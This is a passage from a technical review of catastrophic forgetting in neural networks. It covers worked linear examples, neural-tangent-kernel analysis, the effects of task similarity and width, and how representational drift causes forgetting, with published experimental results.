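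Now a new input (0.8, 0.6) arrives with target 0. The model outputs 0.8, so the error is 0.8 and the gradient is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48). One step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (0.68, −0.24). The loss on the new input falls from 0.32 to 0.08. But the output for the old input falls from 1 to 0.68, and its loss rises from 0 to ½ × 0.32² ≈ 0.051. This increase comes entirely from the curvature term, since the gradient of the old loss was zero before the step.

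If training continues on the new input until the error disappears, the weights reach (0.36, −0.48) and the old loss rises to 0.205. The weights (1, −4/3) fit both inputs perfectly, but gradient descent does not reach them because every gradient on the new input is a multiple of (0.8, 0.6), so the weights can only move along a line in that direction. They stop at the closest point to their starting values that fits the new input.

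Returning to the old data reduces forgetting. If training alternates between the two inputs, reaching zero error on each before switching, the loss on the old input after each round on the new one falls from 0.205 to 0.084 to 0.034. The weights zigzag toward the solution that fits both.

If the new input had been (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, training on it would have changed only $w_2$. The output for (1, 0) depends only on $w_1$, so the model would have forgotten nothing.

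### Overlapping gradients in a deep network

In the linear model, two inputs interfere if they overlap. In a deep network, what matters is the overlap between the gradients of the network's output at the two inputs. For a network with one output $f(x)$, define

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel. A small step on a new example $(x', y')$ with squared-error loss changes the output at an old input $x$ by about

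$$\eta\, K(x, x')\,\bigl(y' - f(x')\bigr)$$

In the two-weight model, the gradient of the output is the input, so $K$ = 0.8. The formula then gives 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.32, which matches the fall from 1 to 0.68. A classifier has many outputs, so each pair of inputs needs a kernel value for every pair of outputs.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, use the kernel to write down the rate of forgetting during a second task:

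$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\sum_{i \in \text{old}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{new}} \Delta_i\, K(x_i, x_j)\, \Delta_j$$

Here $F$ is the rise in the old loss and $\Delta = y - f(x)$ is the remaining error on an example. The theory covers repeated training on fixed data, with one output shared between tasks. If the network has fitted the old examples perfectly, every $\Delta_i$ is zero when training switches to the new task, so the initial rate of forgetting is also zero. Training on the new examples then changes the network's outputs on the old ones, which introduces errors, and the rate of forgetting can rise.

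The kernel is a sum over layers. For two inputs, each layer contributes the overlap between their incoming activations multiplied by the overlap between their backpropagated error signals. Inputs that activate separate sets of units therefore interfere little, which is why French wanted sparser activations. The kernel changes during training if the hidden features change, so a low overlap at the start of a task may not last.

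### What linear regression can show

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) generalized the two-weight example in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Their model has more weights than any one task needs and uses the same output for every task, and a single set of weights of limited magnitude fits all the tasks. They trained the model to convergence on each task, so this is not single-pass learning.

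Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it, which is a projection onto the set of solutions for that task. This never takes the weights further from a solution shared by all tasks, but it can still increase the error on earlier tasks.

Evron and colleagues proved that a model trained on two tasks in sequence forgets nothing, whatever the labels, only if every angle between the subspaces spanned by the tasks' inputs is 0° or 90°. There can be several angles when the tasks contain several examples. At 90° training on one task doesn't affect the other, and at 0° the model has already learned from the first task what it needs for the second.

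A long sequence of tasks can cause almost total forgetting, even when one set of weights would fit them all. In a worst case constructed by Evron and colleagues, each task closely resembles the one before it, so each projection brings the weights barely closer to the shared solution. The small differences between tasks add up, and the last task ends up nearly at right angles to most of the earlier ones. A stream that changes gradually can therefore still cause forgetting.

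Repeating tasks prevents this outcome, but a stream that never revisits old data has no such guarantee. If the tasks return in a fixed cycle, the worst possible forgetting shrinks towards zero as training continues. If each round uses a randomly chosen task, forgetting also shrinks, and its expected value is at most about $9d/k$ for $d$ weights and $k$ rounds of training, regardless of the number of tasks.

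### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that forgetting was greatest when tasks were moderately similar, rather than falling steadily as tasks became more alike. Simple models help explain this pattern.

Evron and colleagues' theory covers a case in which two tasks each leave the weights free to move in only one direction, with an angle $\theta$ between the two directions. After the model has learned each task once, the largest possible error on the old task is proportional to $\cos\theta \sin\theta$, which is zero at 0° and 90° and greatest at 45°. If the model then alternates between the tasks, this error shrinks faster when the tasks are less similar. After ten rounds of both, it is greatest at about 13°.

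If we keep the targets in the two-weight example but reduce the angle $\theta$ between its inputs, the loss on the old task after convergence keeps rising, because it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^4\theta$. Fitting targets of 1 and 0 on nearly identical inputs requires very large weights, which Evron and colleagues rule out by limiting the size of the shared solution. Tasks with similar inputs are harmless only if their targets are also similar.

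This distinction may also matter for an earlier disagreement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) used the neural tangent kernel to argue that the risk of forgetting rises with task similarity. Evron and colleagues trace that conclusion to a loose upper bound, and their own bound for two tasks is tight.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separated the two kinds of similarity in a linear model with one set of weights for both tasks, trained to convergence. Hidden variables generate both the inputs and the targets. Let $\rho_a$ be the correlation between the tasks in how the hidden variables produce the inputs, and $\rho_b$ the correlation in how they produce the targets. The average performance that the model retains on the old task is

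$$R = 1 - \rho_a^2\left(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the model has forgotten nothing, and 0 means that it does no better than before any training. The formula gives these values:

| Input similarity $\rho_a$ | Unrelated targets ($\rho_b$ = 0) | Partly related ($\rho_b$ = 0.5) | Same targets ($\rho_b$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
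| 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the usual dip at intermediate similarity, but performance there falls only 6% below its original level. Training on familiar inputs with new targets does far more damage, and in the worst case leaves the model worse than an untrained one. Hiratani found the same pattern in a nonlinear network on a modified version of permuted MNIST. Retention stayed high when the pixels changed places but fell below the level of an untrained network when the correct outputs changed.

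A class-incremental stream can come close to this bad case when all classes share an output layer. For example, photographs of cats and dogs have much in common, but the network must give them different labels.

The best single-pass evidence comes from *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, in which Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a small "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. The student saw a new random input at every step. It had a separate output layer for each teacher, so its forgetting came entirely from changes in the hidden layer. It forgot most when the teachers' hidden-layer weights were moderately similar. When the teachers were identical, the error on the first task jumped after the switch and then mostly fell back. When they were unrelated, the student forgot little, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it could devote different hidden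 units to each teacher, which is harder when the teachers partly overlap.

In larger networks, they also varied the similarity of the teachers' output weights. Forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of either kind of similarity, but the exact level depended on when they measured forgetting. Very similar tasks caused large errors that later training corrected, while moderately similar tasks did more lasting damage.

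### Does a wider network forget less?

If forgetting depends on how much gradients overlap and how far the weights move, a network with more units per layer might forget less. In a very wide network, each weight needs to change only slightly, and in the limit of infinite width the neural tangent kernel stays constant during training, a regime known as lazy training.

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured how network width affects forgetting, training for five passes over each task. On rotated MNIST, a domain-incremental test with five tasks, widening the hidden layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points. On task-incremental Split CIFAR-100, with separate output layers, making a convolutional network eight times as wide reduced it from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each new task better, so learning less to begin with does not explain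 their lower forgetting. On rotated MNIST, wide networks without replay matched or outperformed the narrowest network with a replay buffer of 125 or 250 images.

In the wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular and the weights moved less, which is consistent with the formulas. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not attribute the reduced forgetting to extra capacity alone, and making networks deeper instead of wider did not reduce forgetting.

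Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, tested much wider networks, with up to 65,536 units. They made five passes over each of five rotated tasks, with one output layer shared by all the tasks. On rotated MNIST, forgetting fell from 37.7 points with 32 units to 26.6 with 32,768, and then stopped falling. On rotated images of clothing (Fashion MNIST), forgetting barely changed, from 46.0 to 44.6 points over the whole range. On rotated photographs of house numbers (SVHN), extra width did not help a network with one hidden layer, and it made forgetting worse in networks with two or three.

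They also proved that the change in a network's outputs on old data is at most proportional to $W^{-\beta}$, where $W$ is the width and $\beta$ is a small positive number that depends on the data. The proof assumes that the relative distance the weights move shrinks with width at this rate. From the distances they measured, they estimated $\beta$ at 0.31 for rotated MNIST and 0.12 for Fashion MNIST, so doubling the width would reduce the distance by about 19% and 8% respectively. Forgetting, measured by accuracy, fell much more slowly with width than the distance did.

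*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, however, found that forgetting hardly depended on width in three kinds of convolutional network trained on Split CIFAR-10, with separate output layers and 30 passes over each task. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that training to high accuracy increases forgetting, and that weights still move a long way in networks wider than those used in practice. Networks of realistic size are therefore not wide enough for lazy training to protect them from forgetting.

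Graldi and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Under the usual scaling of a network's weights and outputs, wider networks train more lazily and forget less. When they used a scaling that lets hidden features change as much in wide networks as in narrow ones, width no longer reduced forgetting. Long training can have a similar effect, because it gives the features time to change even in a wide network. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that width helps under lazy training, provided that training stops early.

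But a completely lazy network learns new tasks poorly. Graldi and colleagues varied how much the features could change on a scale from 0, fully lazy, to 1. On Split CIFAR-10, final accuracy was best at about 0.1, whatever the width. Above that value, forgetting rose sharply and extra width did not help. The best value was higher when tasks were more similar, and it was 1 for a stationary dataset.

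### Forgetting when the data do not change

So far the old and new data have come from different distributions. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, removed that difference. They randomly divided an image collection into chunks with the same mix of classes, then trained a network with one output layer for all the classes on one chunk at a time. In most of their experiments, the network made multiple passes over each chunk: 50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 100 for Tiny ImageNet.

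They compared three ways of training with DER++, a replay method, on the same images. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | All data at once | Ten random chunks | Ten tasks with different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 53.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.6 | 50.5 | 39.0 |

About half of the total drop (50% on CIFAR-100 and 47% on Tiny ImageNet) occurred because the data arrived in pieces, without any change in the distribution.

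To find out why, Lee and Storkey tracked a network's accuracy during plain training on 50 chunks. The network learned each chunk, reaching 100% accuracy while training on it. Soon after it moved to the next chunk, its accuracy on the earlier one fell to about the level for images it had never seen. The curvature argument applies here too, because the network has closely fitted one sample of images, and fitting the next just as closely moves the weights away from that solution.

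The forgetting here was a loss of close fit to particular training images, while the network's general ability to recognise the classes improved. Accuracy on held-out images rose as more chunks arrived, so the usual measures would have shown little or no forgetting. The network's final accuracy was still well below that of a network that could revisit all the images.

The figure of one half is specific to this comparison, because DER++ already repairs much of the damage from a change of classes, which makes the other causes look larger. Plain training did about as well as DER++ and the other continual-learning methods on random chunks, but it does much worse when the classes arrive in sequence. Without replay, then, the change in distribution would account for far more than half of the drop. The number of chunks also matters. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to around 45% with chunks of 1,000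 images.

Averaging the network's weights from the end of each chunk recovered part of the loss. With the smallest chunks, it raised accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on Tiny ImageNet. It also helped in Lee and Storkey's tests on true single-pass streams with changing classes and 100 stored images. It raised the accuracy of DER++ from 41.2% to 52.3% on task-incremental CIFAR-100, but that of plain replay only from 5.6% to 7.8% on class-incremental Tiny ImageNet, where the output layer was shared.

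In single-pass research, the shuffled baseline already involves a form of chunking, since each batch is a tiny chunk that the network sees once. Lee and Storkey argue that the best online methods had come close to this baseline, so further progress would require learning more from each batch. Their networks fit larger chunks perfectly and then lost that fit, but a network that takes a single step on each batch has no perfect fit to lose. Its shortfall may be due more to under-learning than to forgetting.

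### When a stream is only briefly biased

Real streams are rarely as evenly mixed as these chunks. Even if the overall proportions never change, a few batches in a row may contain too many images of one kind.

Taylor, Patil and Dovrolis (2025), in *Before Forgetting, There's Learning*, studied such short-lived biases in online learning from streams of images drawn from ImageNet and from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Training used no labels, so there was no classification output layer to share or separate. Biases within single batches or short stretches severely impaired learning, even though they were too small to notice in the stream as a whole. Taylor and colleagues call this "catastrophic non-learning" rather than forgetting, because the network fails to acquire good representations to begin with.

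A store of past examples can help with both problems, but Taylor and colleagues found that the best store for one conflicts with the best store for the other, so they used a separate store for each. Because they trained without labels, we cannot tell from their results how much the same biases would harm a classifier trained on labelled examples.

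## How do internal representations drift, and when does drift cause forgetting?

Drift causes forgetting in two ways. The representations of old classes may stay distinct but move to where the output layer misclassifies them, and refitting that layer can then correct the errors. Or the representations of different classes may overlap, and then no new output layer can fully separate them.

### Two classes change places

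Suppose a network represents each image as two numbers and has learned to map every cat image to (1, 0) and every dog image to (0, 1). The output layer has weights (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, so the cat score is the first number, the dog score is the second, and the network classifies every image correctly. Training on other data then changes the earlier layers so that they map cat images to (0, 1) and dog images to (1, 0), while the output layer stays the same.

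The network now classifies every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, so its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%. This loss is entirely due to readout misalignment, because the representation still separates the classes as well as before, and swapping the output layer's two sets of weights would restore perfect accuracy.

The distance a representation moves is a poor predictor of forgetting. In the swap, each class moves about 1.4 units. If both classes had instead shifted by (3, 3), they would have moved about 4.2 units, but the network would have forgotten nothing, because adding 3 to both scores doesn't change which is larger.

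### Drift that no output layer can repair

The representations of real cat images vary from image to image. Suppose each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The centres are 1.41 apart, so the line halfway between them is about 3.5 standard deviations from each, and only about two images in 10,000 fall on the wrong side. If training on other data moves the centres to 0.4 apart without changing the clouds' width, the halfway line is one standard deviation from each centre, and about 16% of images fall on the wrong side. Refitting the output layer cannot lower that error rate, because many of the representations could now have come from either class, so the lost accuracy is feature forgetting.

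A linear output layer can also fail when the classes do not overlap. If half the cats land on (0, 0) and half on (1, 1), while the dogs split between (1, 0) and (0, 1), no straight line can put more than three of the four groups on the correct side. A classifier with curved boundaries could still get every image right, which is one reason researchers disagree about what refitting a linear layer proves.

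### Which movements an output layer can see

The harmless shift and the harmful swap suggest dividing drift according to its effect on the scores. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, did this for networks with a separate output layer for each task. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of an old task's output layer, with one row per class, and let $\Delta h$ be the change in the representation of an old input. The scores change by $W \Delta h$. The rows of $W$ span a subspace called the range, and everything at right angles to it is the null space. Any change splits into two parts:

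$$\Delta h = CC^{\top}\Delta h + NN^{\top}\Delta h$$

The columns of $C$ and $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the range and the null space, respectively. Since $W N = 0$, movement in the null space does not change the old scores. The null space is usually large. For example, a task with ten classes has a range of at most ten dimensions, so a representation with 512 numbers has a null space of at least 502 dimensions. Movement in the range can cause forgetting, but it doesn't always. The shift by (3, 3) lies in the range, but it changes both scores equally, so the predicted class stays the same.

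To test the idea, Anthes and colleagues trained a linear network with 11 hidden units on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. During the second task, they multiplied the part of each hidden-layer gradient in the old range by $\alpha$ and the part in the null space by $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the network kept its accuracy on the first task about as well as a network with a frozen hidden layer, and it learned the second task as well as an unrestricted one. Lowering $\beta$ as well made it learn the second task less well without improving its accuracy on the first.

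In a deep network the free directions are harder to find, because a change in one layer affects all the layers above it. Anthes and colleagues estimated them from the gradients of the old task's loss and repeated the experiment on two halves of CIFAR-10. Keeping updates within the estimated null space removed nearly all the forgetting but slightly reduced performance on the second task. The estimate had to be updated often using old data, so the method is suited to analysis rather than online learning. It also requires the old output layers to stay fixed. With a shared output layer, training on new classes also changes the old classes' weights, so a direction that was once harmless may later cause forgetting.

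### How much of the loss is misalignment?

The swap is an extreme case, and in a trained network misalignment and feature forgetting occur together. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each contributes. The researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks of ten classes from CIFAR-100, with a separate output layer for each task. They ran the sequence five times, with classes randomly assigned to tasks. They do not report the number of passes over each task, so the result is not evidence about single-pass learning.

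In one study, researchers fitted new output layers for all the tasks to the current representation after each task. They counted any drop in accuracy that remained with the new layers as true forgetting. They attributed the difference in accuracy between the new and original layers to misalignment between the original layers and the changed representation. As further tasks arrived, accuracy dropped quickly with the original layers but much less with the new ones, and misalignment accounted for the largest part of the lost accuracy.

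They then asked what sort of movement had caused it. A Procrustes alignment finds the rotation $R$, uniform scaling $s$ and shift $t$ that bring the current representations $h'_i$ as close as possible to the ones $h_i$ recorded just after the network learned the task:

$$\min_{s,\,R,\,t}\ \sum_i \left\| s R h'_i + t - h_i \right\|^2$$

The original output layer then classifies the realigned representations. In the cat-and-dog swap, a half-turn about the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) returns both classes to where they started, so the alignment would close the whole gap between the original and the refitted layers. In the trained network, it closed about half of the gap. That half came from the representations of old images rotating, shifting or changing size together, which kept the shape of their arrangement the same. The rest came from changes of shape, such as stretching along one axis, which a refitted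 linear layer could accommodate but a Procrustes alignment could not undo.

A refitted layer may also do well on a task even if the network has retained nothing from training on it, because features learned for other tasks can be useful. Anthes and colleagues tested this by fitting output layers for tasks the network had not yet trained on. These layers did fairly well, so some of the apparent retention is transfer. But accuracy jumped when the network trained on the task itself and stayed above its earlier level even after several more tasks, so the network had kept some of what it learned specifically for that task.

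Widening the last hidden layer reduced feature forgetting and misalignment, including the part of the misalignment that Procrustes alignment could undo. The wider networks had initially learned each task no better than the narrower ones, so the difference arose afterwards.

### Following individual features

These measurements treat the representation as a single cloud of points. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe drift at a finer level, borrowing from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. They assume that a layer encodes many separate features, meaning patterns such as "yellow" or "curved edge", and that each feature has its own direction in the layer's activations:

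$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input, and the vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes that feature. A layer can encode more features than it has units, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others as noise.

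In this account training can do two things to a feature vector: rotate it or change its length. Rotation towards another feature makes the two overlap. Shortening makes the feature fade. To measure how cleanly a layer encodes a feature, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

which is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and falls as it comes to share its direction. The formula gives these values for a layer with two features:

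| Arrangement | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right angle, both of length 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right angle, feature 1 at half length | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° apart, both of length 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60° apart, feature 1 at half length | 0.50 | 0.94 |

A fading feature thus loses capacity only if it overlaps with other features, which gain what it loses. For example, the width of the cat and dog clouds that ran together comes from other features of the images. Once the difference between cat and dog shrinks relative to that width, no output layer can recover the difference.

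A feature can keep all its capacity and still cause errors. In the second row, feature 1 is perfectly readable, but an output layer fitted to its old length now receives half as much signal as before. This is also misalignment, and refitting the output layer fixes it.

### What makes a feature move

To find out which features training disturbs, Masip and colleagues analysed a toy model whose output is $w \cdot \sum_i f_i(x)\phi_i$. It learns the feature vectors and the output weights $w$ by gradient descent on the squared error. The features themselves are known in advance, which is never true of a real network. When the model trains on a new task with its own output weights $w$, the average step for feature $i$ is

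$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_i] = -\eta\Bigl(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Bigr)\,w$$

In this formula, $\gamma_j = w\cdot\phi_j$ is how strongly the new output relies on feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$ over the new data, and $\beta_i$ is the average of $f_i$ times the correct answer. The bracket is the average of $f_i$ times the model's error, so a feature moves along $w$ if it is active on inputs that the model gets wrong. The output of an old task with weights $w_{\text{old}}$ relies on feature $i$ with strength $w_{\text{old}}\cdot\phi_i$. The step changes this strength unless $w$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are at right angles, in which case the movement lies in the old task's null space.

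In the best case, the new task activates none of the old features, so the bracket is zero for each of them and they don't change. But with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, old features that receive no gradient slowly fade.

The largest updates occur when old features are active together in the new task, the new output relies on them, and they now point to the opposite answer. Features that are active but irrelevant to the new task are also at risk, because the new loss does not reward the model for keeping them readable.

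Masip and colleagues tested this in a model with 80 features in 20 dimensions, trained on five tasks in turn for 10,000 passes each, with separate output weights for each task. When tasks shared no features, there was almost no forgetting. When they shared all of them, old tasks lost 33% of their original performance if the features' meanings were reversed and 36% if the old features became irrelevant. If the meanings stayed the same, the loss was still 21%, but refitting the output weights removed nearly all of it. This loss occurred because the feature vectors had grown longer with further training, while the old output weights were still fitted to the shorter ones.

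When the meanings were reversed, refitting left a loss of 16%, even though the features had gained both length and capacity. Masip and colleagues attribute this to the new task rearranging the features relative to one another. Output weights for a crowded layer depend on some interference cancelling out, and it no longer did in the new arrangement. High capacity therefore does not guarantee that an old task can be recovered.

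Adding outputs increased forgetting, because the gradient leaves a feature unchanged only if the feature is orthogonal to all of them. In a layer with $m$ dimensions and $p$ outputs, as few as $m - p$ directions may meet this condition. Adding layers increased forgetting further, even without nonlinear functions between them. When tasks shared features, deep versions of the model lost nearly all of the old features' capacity. When tasks shared no features, deep versions still forgot somewhat, apparently because the feature vectors grew. Masip and colleagues suggest that keeping a feature's direction requires every layer to change in step, whereas any single layer can weaken the feature, so fading should be the more common outcome in deep networks.

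A shared output layer can also make features drift. While the network trains on new classes, the correct score for every old class is zero, so the gradient pushes active features away from the old classes' weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this push is proportional to the probability the network gives to the old class, so it is strong when a new image resembles an old class and negligible when the network is sure that the image does not.

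### Fading in a vision transformer

Researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. A crosscoder does this for several networks together. It computes one shared list of feature activations from all of them and uses a separate decoder to rebuild each network's activations. Masip and colleagues applied a crosscoder to copies of one network saved after each task. Each copy's decoder has a vector for every feature, which shows how the network encoded that feature at that stage.

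Masip and colleagues trained a small six-layer vision transformer on the five two-class tasks of Split CIFAR-10, with a separate output layer for each task and 100 passes over each task's data. They followed the five features that mattered most for each task. Accuracy on each task fell as later tasks arrived. The feature vectors grew while their task was being learned and mostly shrank afterwards. The network trained without weight decay, so the shrinkage must have come from the new tasks. The features' capacity hardly changed once differences in vector length were removed, so growing overlap was not the main problem.

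Masip and colleagues then tried to undo the misalignment by building a new output layer for each task from the current feature vectors, weighted by each feature's original importance. This should have restored accuracy if misalignment were the only problem. Accuracy recovered only for the first task, which shared features with the second, and barely improved for the others. They conclude that fading was the dominant cause.

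That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, which also used separate output layers and found that misalignment accounted for most of the loss. However, Anthes and colleagues made their repairs by fitting new output layers to data, while Masip and colleagues assembled theirs from the crosscoder's features. If those features miss part of what the network uses, the assembled layer will fail even where a fitted one would succeed.

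Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. The experiments used one small network on one simple dataset, with a single order of classes and four random starts. Crosscoder features are approximations that can differ from one training run to the next, and nobody has tested how much the findings depend on them. When the same network had one shared output layer, the features faded less and overlapped more.

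*Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (Gu, Shim and Shkurti, 2023) provides some independent support for fading. It counted how many directions in the representation varied appreciably between images, using Split CIFAR-100 with one shared output layer and 50 passes over each task. When a network trained on all the classes seen so far, this count grew with the number of classes, and about 80 of the 512 directions were enough to classify 100 classes well. Under plain sequential training, the count did not grow, and the directions that had mattered for old classes shrank to low variance as the network learned new ones.

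### Which layers drift most

Some layers drift more than others. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* and *Keep Moving* examined only the final representation, but *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* compared layers in the same three kinds of network it used to test width (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). Its main experiments again used two CIFAR-10 tasks, each with a separate output layer and about 30 training passes.

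During the second task, the layers nearest the input barely changed, while those nearest the output changed a great deal, as measured by a similarity score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. The results of two interventions were consistent with this. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. Resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights after the second task restored much of the lost accuracy on the first, while resetting the same number of low layers helped much less.

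The pattern also held when the tasks shared one output layer. The labels in that test were broad categories, and only their contents changed between tasks. For example, "household electrical devices" might include lamps in the first task and televisions in the second. These networks usually trained for 60 or 90 passes over each task's data.

Another experiment trained a linear classifier on activations from throughout the network after it had forgotten the first task. The table gives percentage accuracy on that task.

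| | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 79.7 | 77.1 | 86.9 |
| After the second task | 58.8 | 59.2 | 47.5 |
| New linear classifier, after the second task | 79.0 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| New linear classifier, untrained network | 54.3 | 42.0 | 44.7 |

The new classifier recovered almost all of the lost accuracy in two of the networks and most of it in DenseNet. But it relied more on earlier layers and less on the final ones than a similar classifier trained before the forgetting. Earlier layers can therefore retain information about the old task that the final representation has lost, and an output layer attached only to the final representation would not have access to it.

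Part of the drift in the upper layers came from the second task's new output layer, which started with random weights. Gradients passing back through those weights disturbed the layers beneath. When the new output layer was trained alone for up to five passes before the rest of the network, the network forgot less of the first task and learned the second about as well. When old and new classes share an output layer, the arrival of new classes can also abruptly displace old representations.

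As new tasks arrived in Masip and colleagues' transformer, the features of old tasks gained capacity and length in the two earlier layers they examined. They tentatively treat this as a discrepancy with the older finding that early layers are stable. The two results may be compatible, because the similarity score in the older work would not change if the activations grew uniformly. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* also contains slight evidence that learning a second task can improve the lower layers. When the lower layers kept their weights from after the second task and the upper layers were reset to their earlier weights and retrained on the first task, accuracy sometimes ended higher than it had been before any forgetting.

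### Accurate networks that keep drifting

Research on the brain gives a reason to be cautious about protecting old knowledge by holding its representations fixed. Neuroscientists reserve the term "representational drift" for gradual change in how neurons respond to something familiar while behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven et al., 2025) reviews evidence of it in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. It is especially pronounced in the hippocampus, a region that learns quickly, though some recordings have found very stable responses.

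In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) looked for the same combination in artificial networks. They trained a ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes, split into 20 tasks of five classes each, with up to 60 passes over each task. The network had one output layer for all the classes, but at test time a task label restricted its choice to the five in that task. After each task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network.

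With experience replay, the network stayed accurate on old tasks, but its representation of the first task's images drifted further with every new task, fastest in the network's later stages. Images of the same class still clustered together, and the similarities between images changed much less than the individual representation vectors did. Elastic weight consolidation, at the strong setting that Si and Qin used, almost froze the representations, but the network then learned later tasks poorly. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to reproduce its earlier scores for old classes on the new images, fell between the other two methods in both how much the representations drifted and how well the network learned later tasks.

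They found a similar result in a recurrent network, which processes inputs over time, after training it repeatedly on 18 simple cognitive tasks. The tasks shared one set of outputs, and an input signal indicated which task to perform. With replay, nearly all of the network's accuracies on old tasks were at least 95%, even though the correlation between its activity at the first and last checkpoints had fallen to 0.59.

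Replay allows this because training on the stored examples keeps adjusting the output and upper layers to changes in the layers below. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that stronger replay reduced the change in the upper layers during one further task, but even smaller changes can add up over 19 further tasks.

### Does suppressing drift help?

Si and Qin also suppressed the drift directly. They kept replay and added a penalty on how far the first task's images moved from their original representations in the last two stages of the network:

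$$L = L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda\,\bigl\langle d\bigl(r_\theta(x),\, r_1(x)\bigr)\bigr\rangle$$

Here $r_1(x)$ is the representation recorded after the first task, $r_\theta(x)$ is the current one, $d$ is a normalised squared distance, and the angle brackets denote an average over the images and the two stages. As $\lambda$ increased, drift fell and accuracy on the first task held steady, but the network learned new tasks less well.

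This does not establish that drift itself helps learning. Drift may be an unavoidable effect of the weight changes that new tasks require, and the penalty may obstruct those changes for reasons unrelated to drift. Si and Qin acknowledge both points and add that another form of anchoring might do less harm. Van der Veldt and colleagues also regard drift as a by-product of learning well, not a means of doing so.

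*Keep Moving* compared replay with elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-10 followed by ten CIFAR-100 tasks, using separate output layers. Among networks that retained the first task equally well, those trained with replay learned the last task better. Their old representations also kept moving, both in the range of the old output layer and in its null space. Elastic weight consolidation restricted both kinds of movement, although movement in the null space does not change the old layer's outputs. One likely reason for the difference is that training on old examples allows changes within the range that leave the old answers intact.

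Backward feature projection, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, makes use of this freedom. It allows the representation to change as long as a linear map can turn the new one back into the old. The network keeps a copy of itself from the end of the previous task, and training adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{BFP}} = \left\| A\,h(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \right\|$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ comes from the saved copy and the network learns the matrix $A$ along with everything else. If weights $w$ separated cats from dogs in the old representation and the penalty is zero, then $w\cdot h_{\text{old}}(x) = (A^{\top}w)\cdot h(x)$, so the weights $A^{\top}w$ separate them equally well in the new one.

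In the cat-and-dog swap, a matrix that exchanges the two coordinates brings the penalty to zero, whereas a rule that held each representation in place would have resisted the change. If cats and dogs collapsed onto one point, no matrix could map that point back to two, so the penalty would stay positive. The method therefore resists feature forgetting but permits misalignment, and the output layer must adjust to the new representations with the help of replay.

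Gu and colleagues added three versions of the penalty to the replay method DER++ and tested them in class-incremental learning with one shared output layer. They trained for 50 to 100 passes over each task so that underfitting would not obscure the forgetting. Rigid matching fixes $A$ so that the new representation must equal the old one, and the nonlinear version replaces $A$ with a small network. The table gives final average accuracy in per cent.

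| Dataset and stored images | DER++ alone | Rigid matching | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 38.9 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
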